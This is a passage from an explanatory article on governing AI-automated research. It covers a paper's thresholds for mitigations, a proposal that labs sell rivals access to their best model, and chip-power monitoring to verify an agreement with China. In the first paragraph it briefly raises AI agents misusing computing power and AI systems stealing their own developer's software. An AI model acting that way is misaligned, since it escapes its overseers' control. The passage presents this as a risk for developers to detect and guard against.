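An earlier proposal, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), offers more definite thresholds. It drew on a workshop of 20 experts, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities. One threshold is reached when AI does most of a laboratory's research and engineering, meaning that losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems, and be able to detect agents that misuse computing power. A second threshold is reached when agents could rapidly gain catastrophic abilities with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. By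 then, a developer should promptly tell its government about new dangers and be able to protect its software from theft, including by its own AI systems. The group stressed that the thresholds were meant to aid discussion and were not binding.

Jeremy Howard has suggested that the leading laboratory should not use its best model for frontier work. A related rule would let the leader use the model but require it to sell the same access to researchers at rival laboratories. Automating research would then give a company less of an advantage, and so less reason to rush. In the short run, though, the rule would speed up the rivals, and a regulator would have to check that they were getting the real model at a fair price.

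Any limit on the laboratories raises the problem of foreign rivals. Axios reported that when the laboratories called for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because, he said, China would not join it. An agreement with China would need a way to detect cheating, and IFP hopes to use the chips for this. A large training run makes thousands of chips draw power in step, while answering customers' requests uses power more evenly. A meter outside a data centre might tell the two apart without revealing anyone's code. Operators could disguise one as the other at some cost, and inspectors would still have to find undeclared data centres. By IFP's more optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on such technology.
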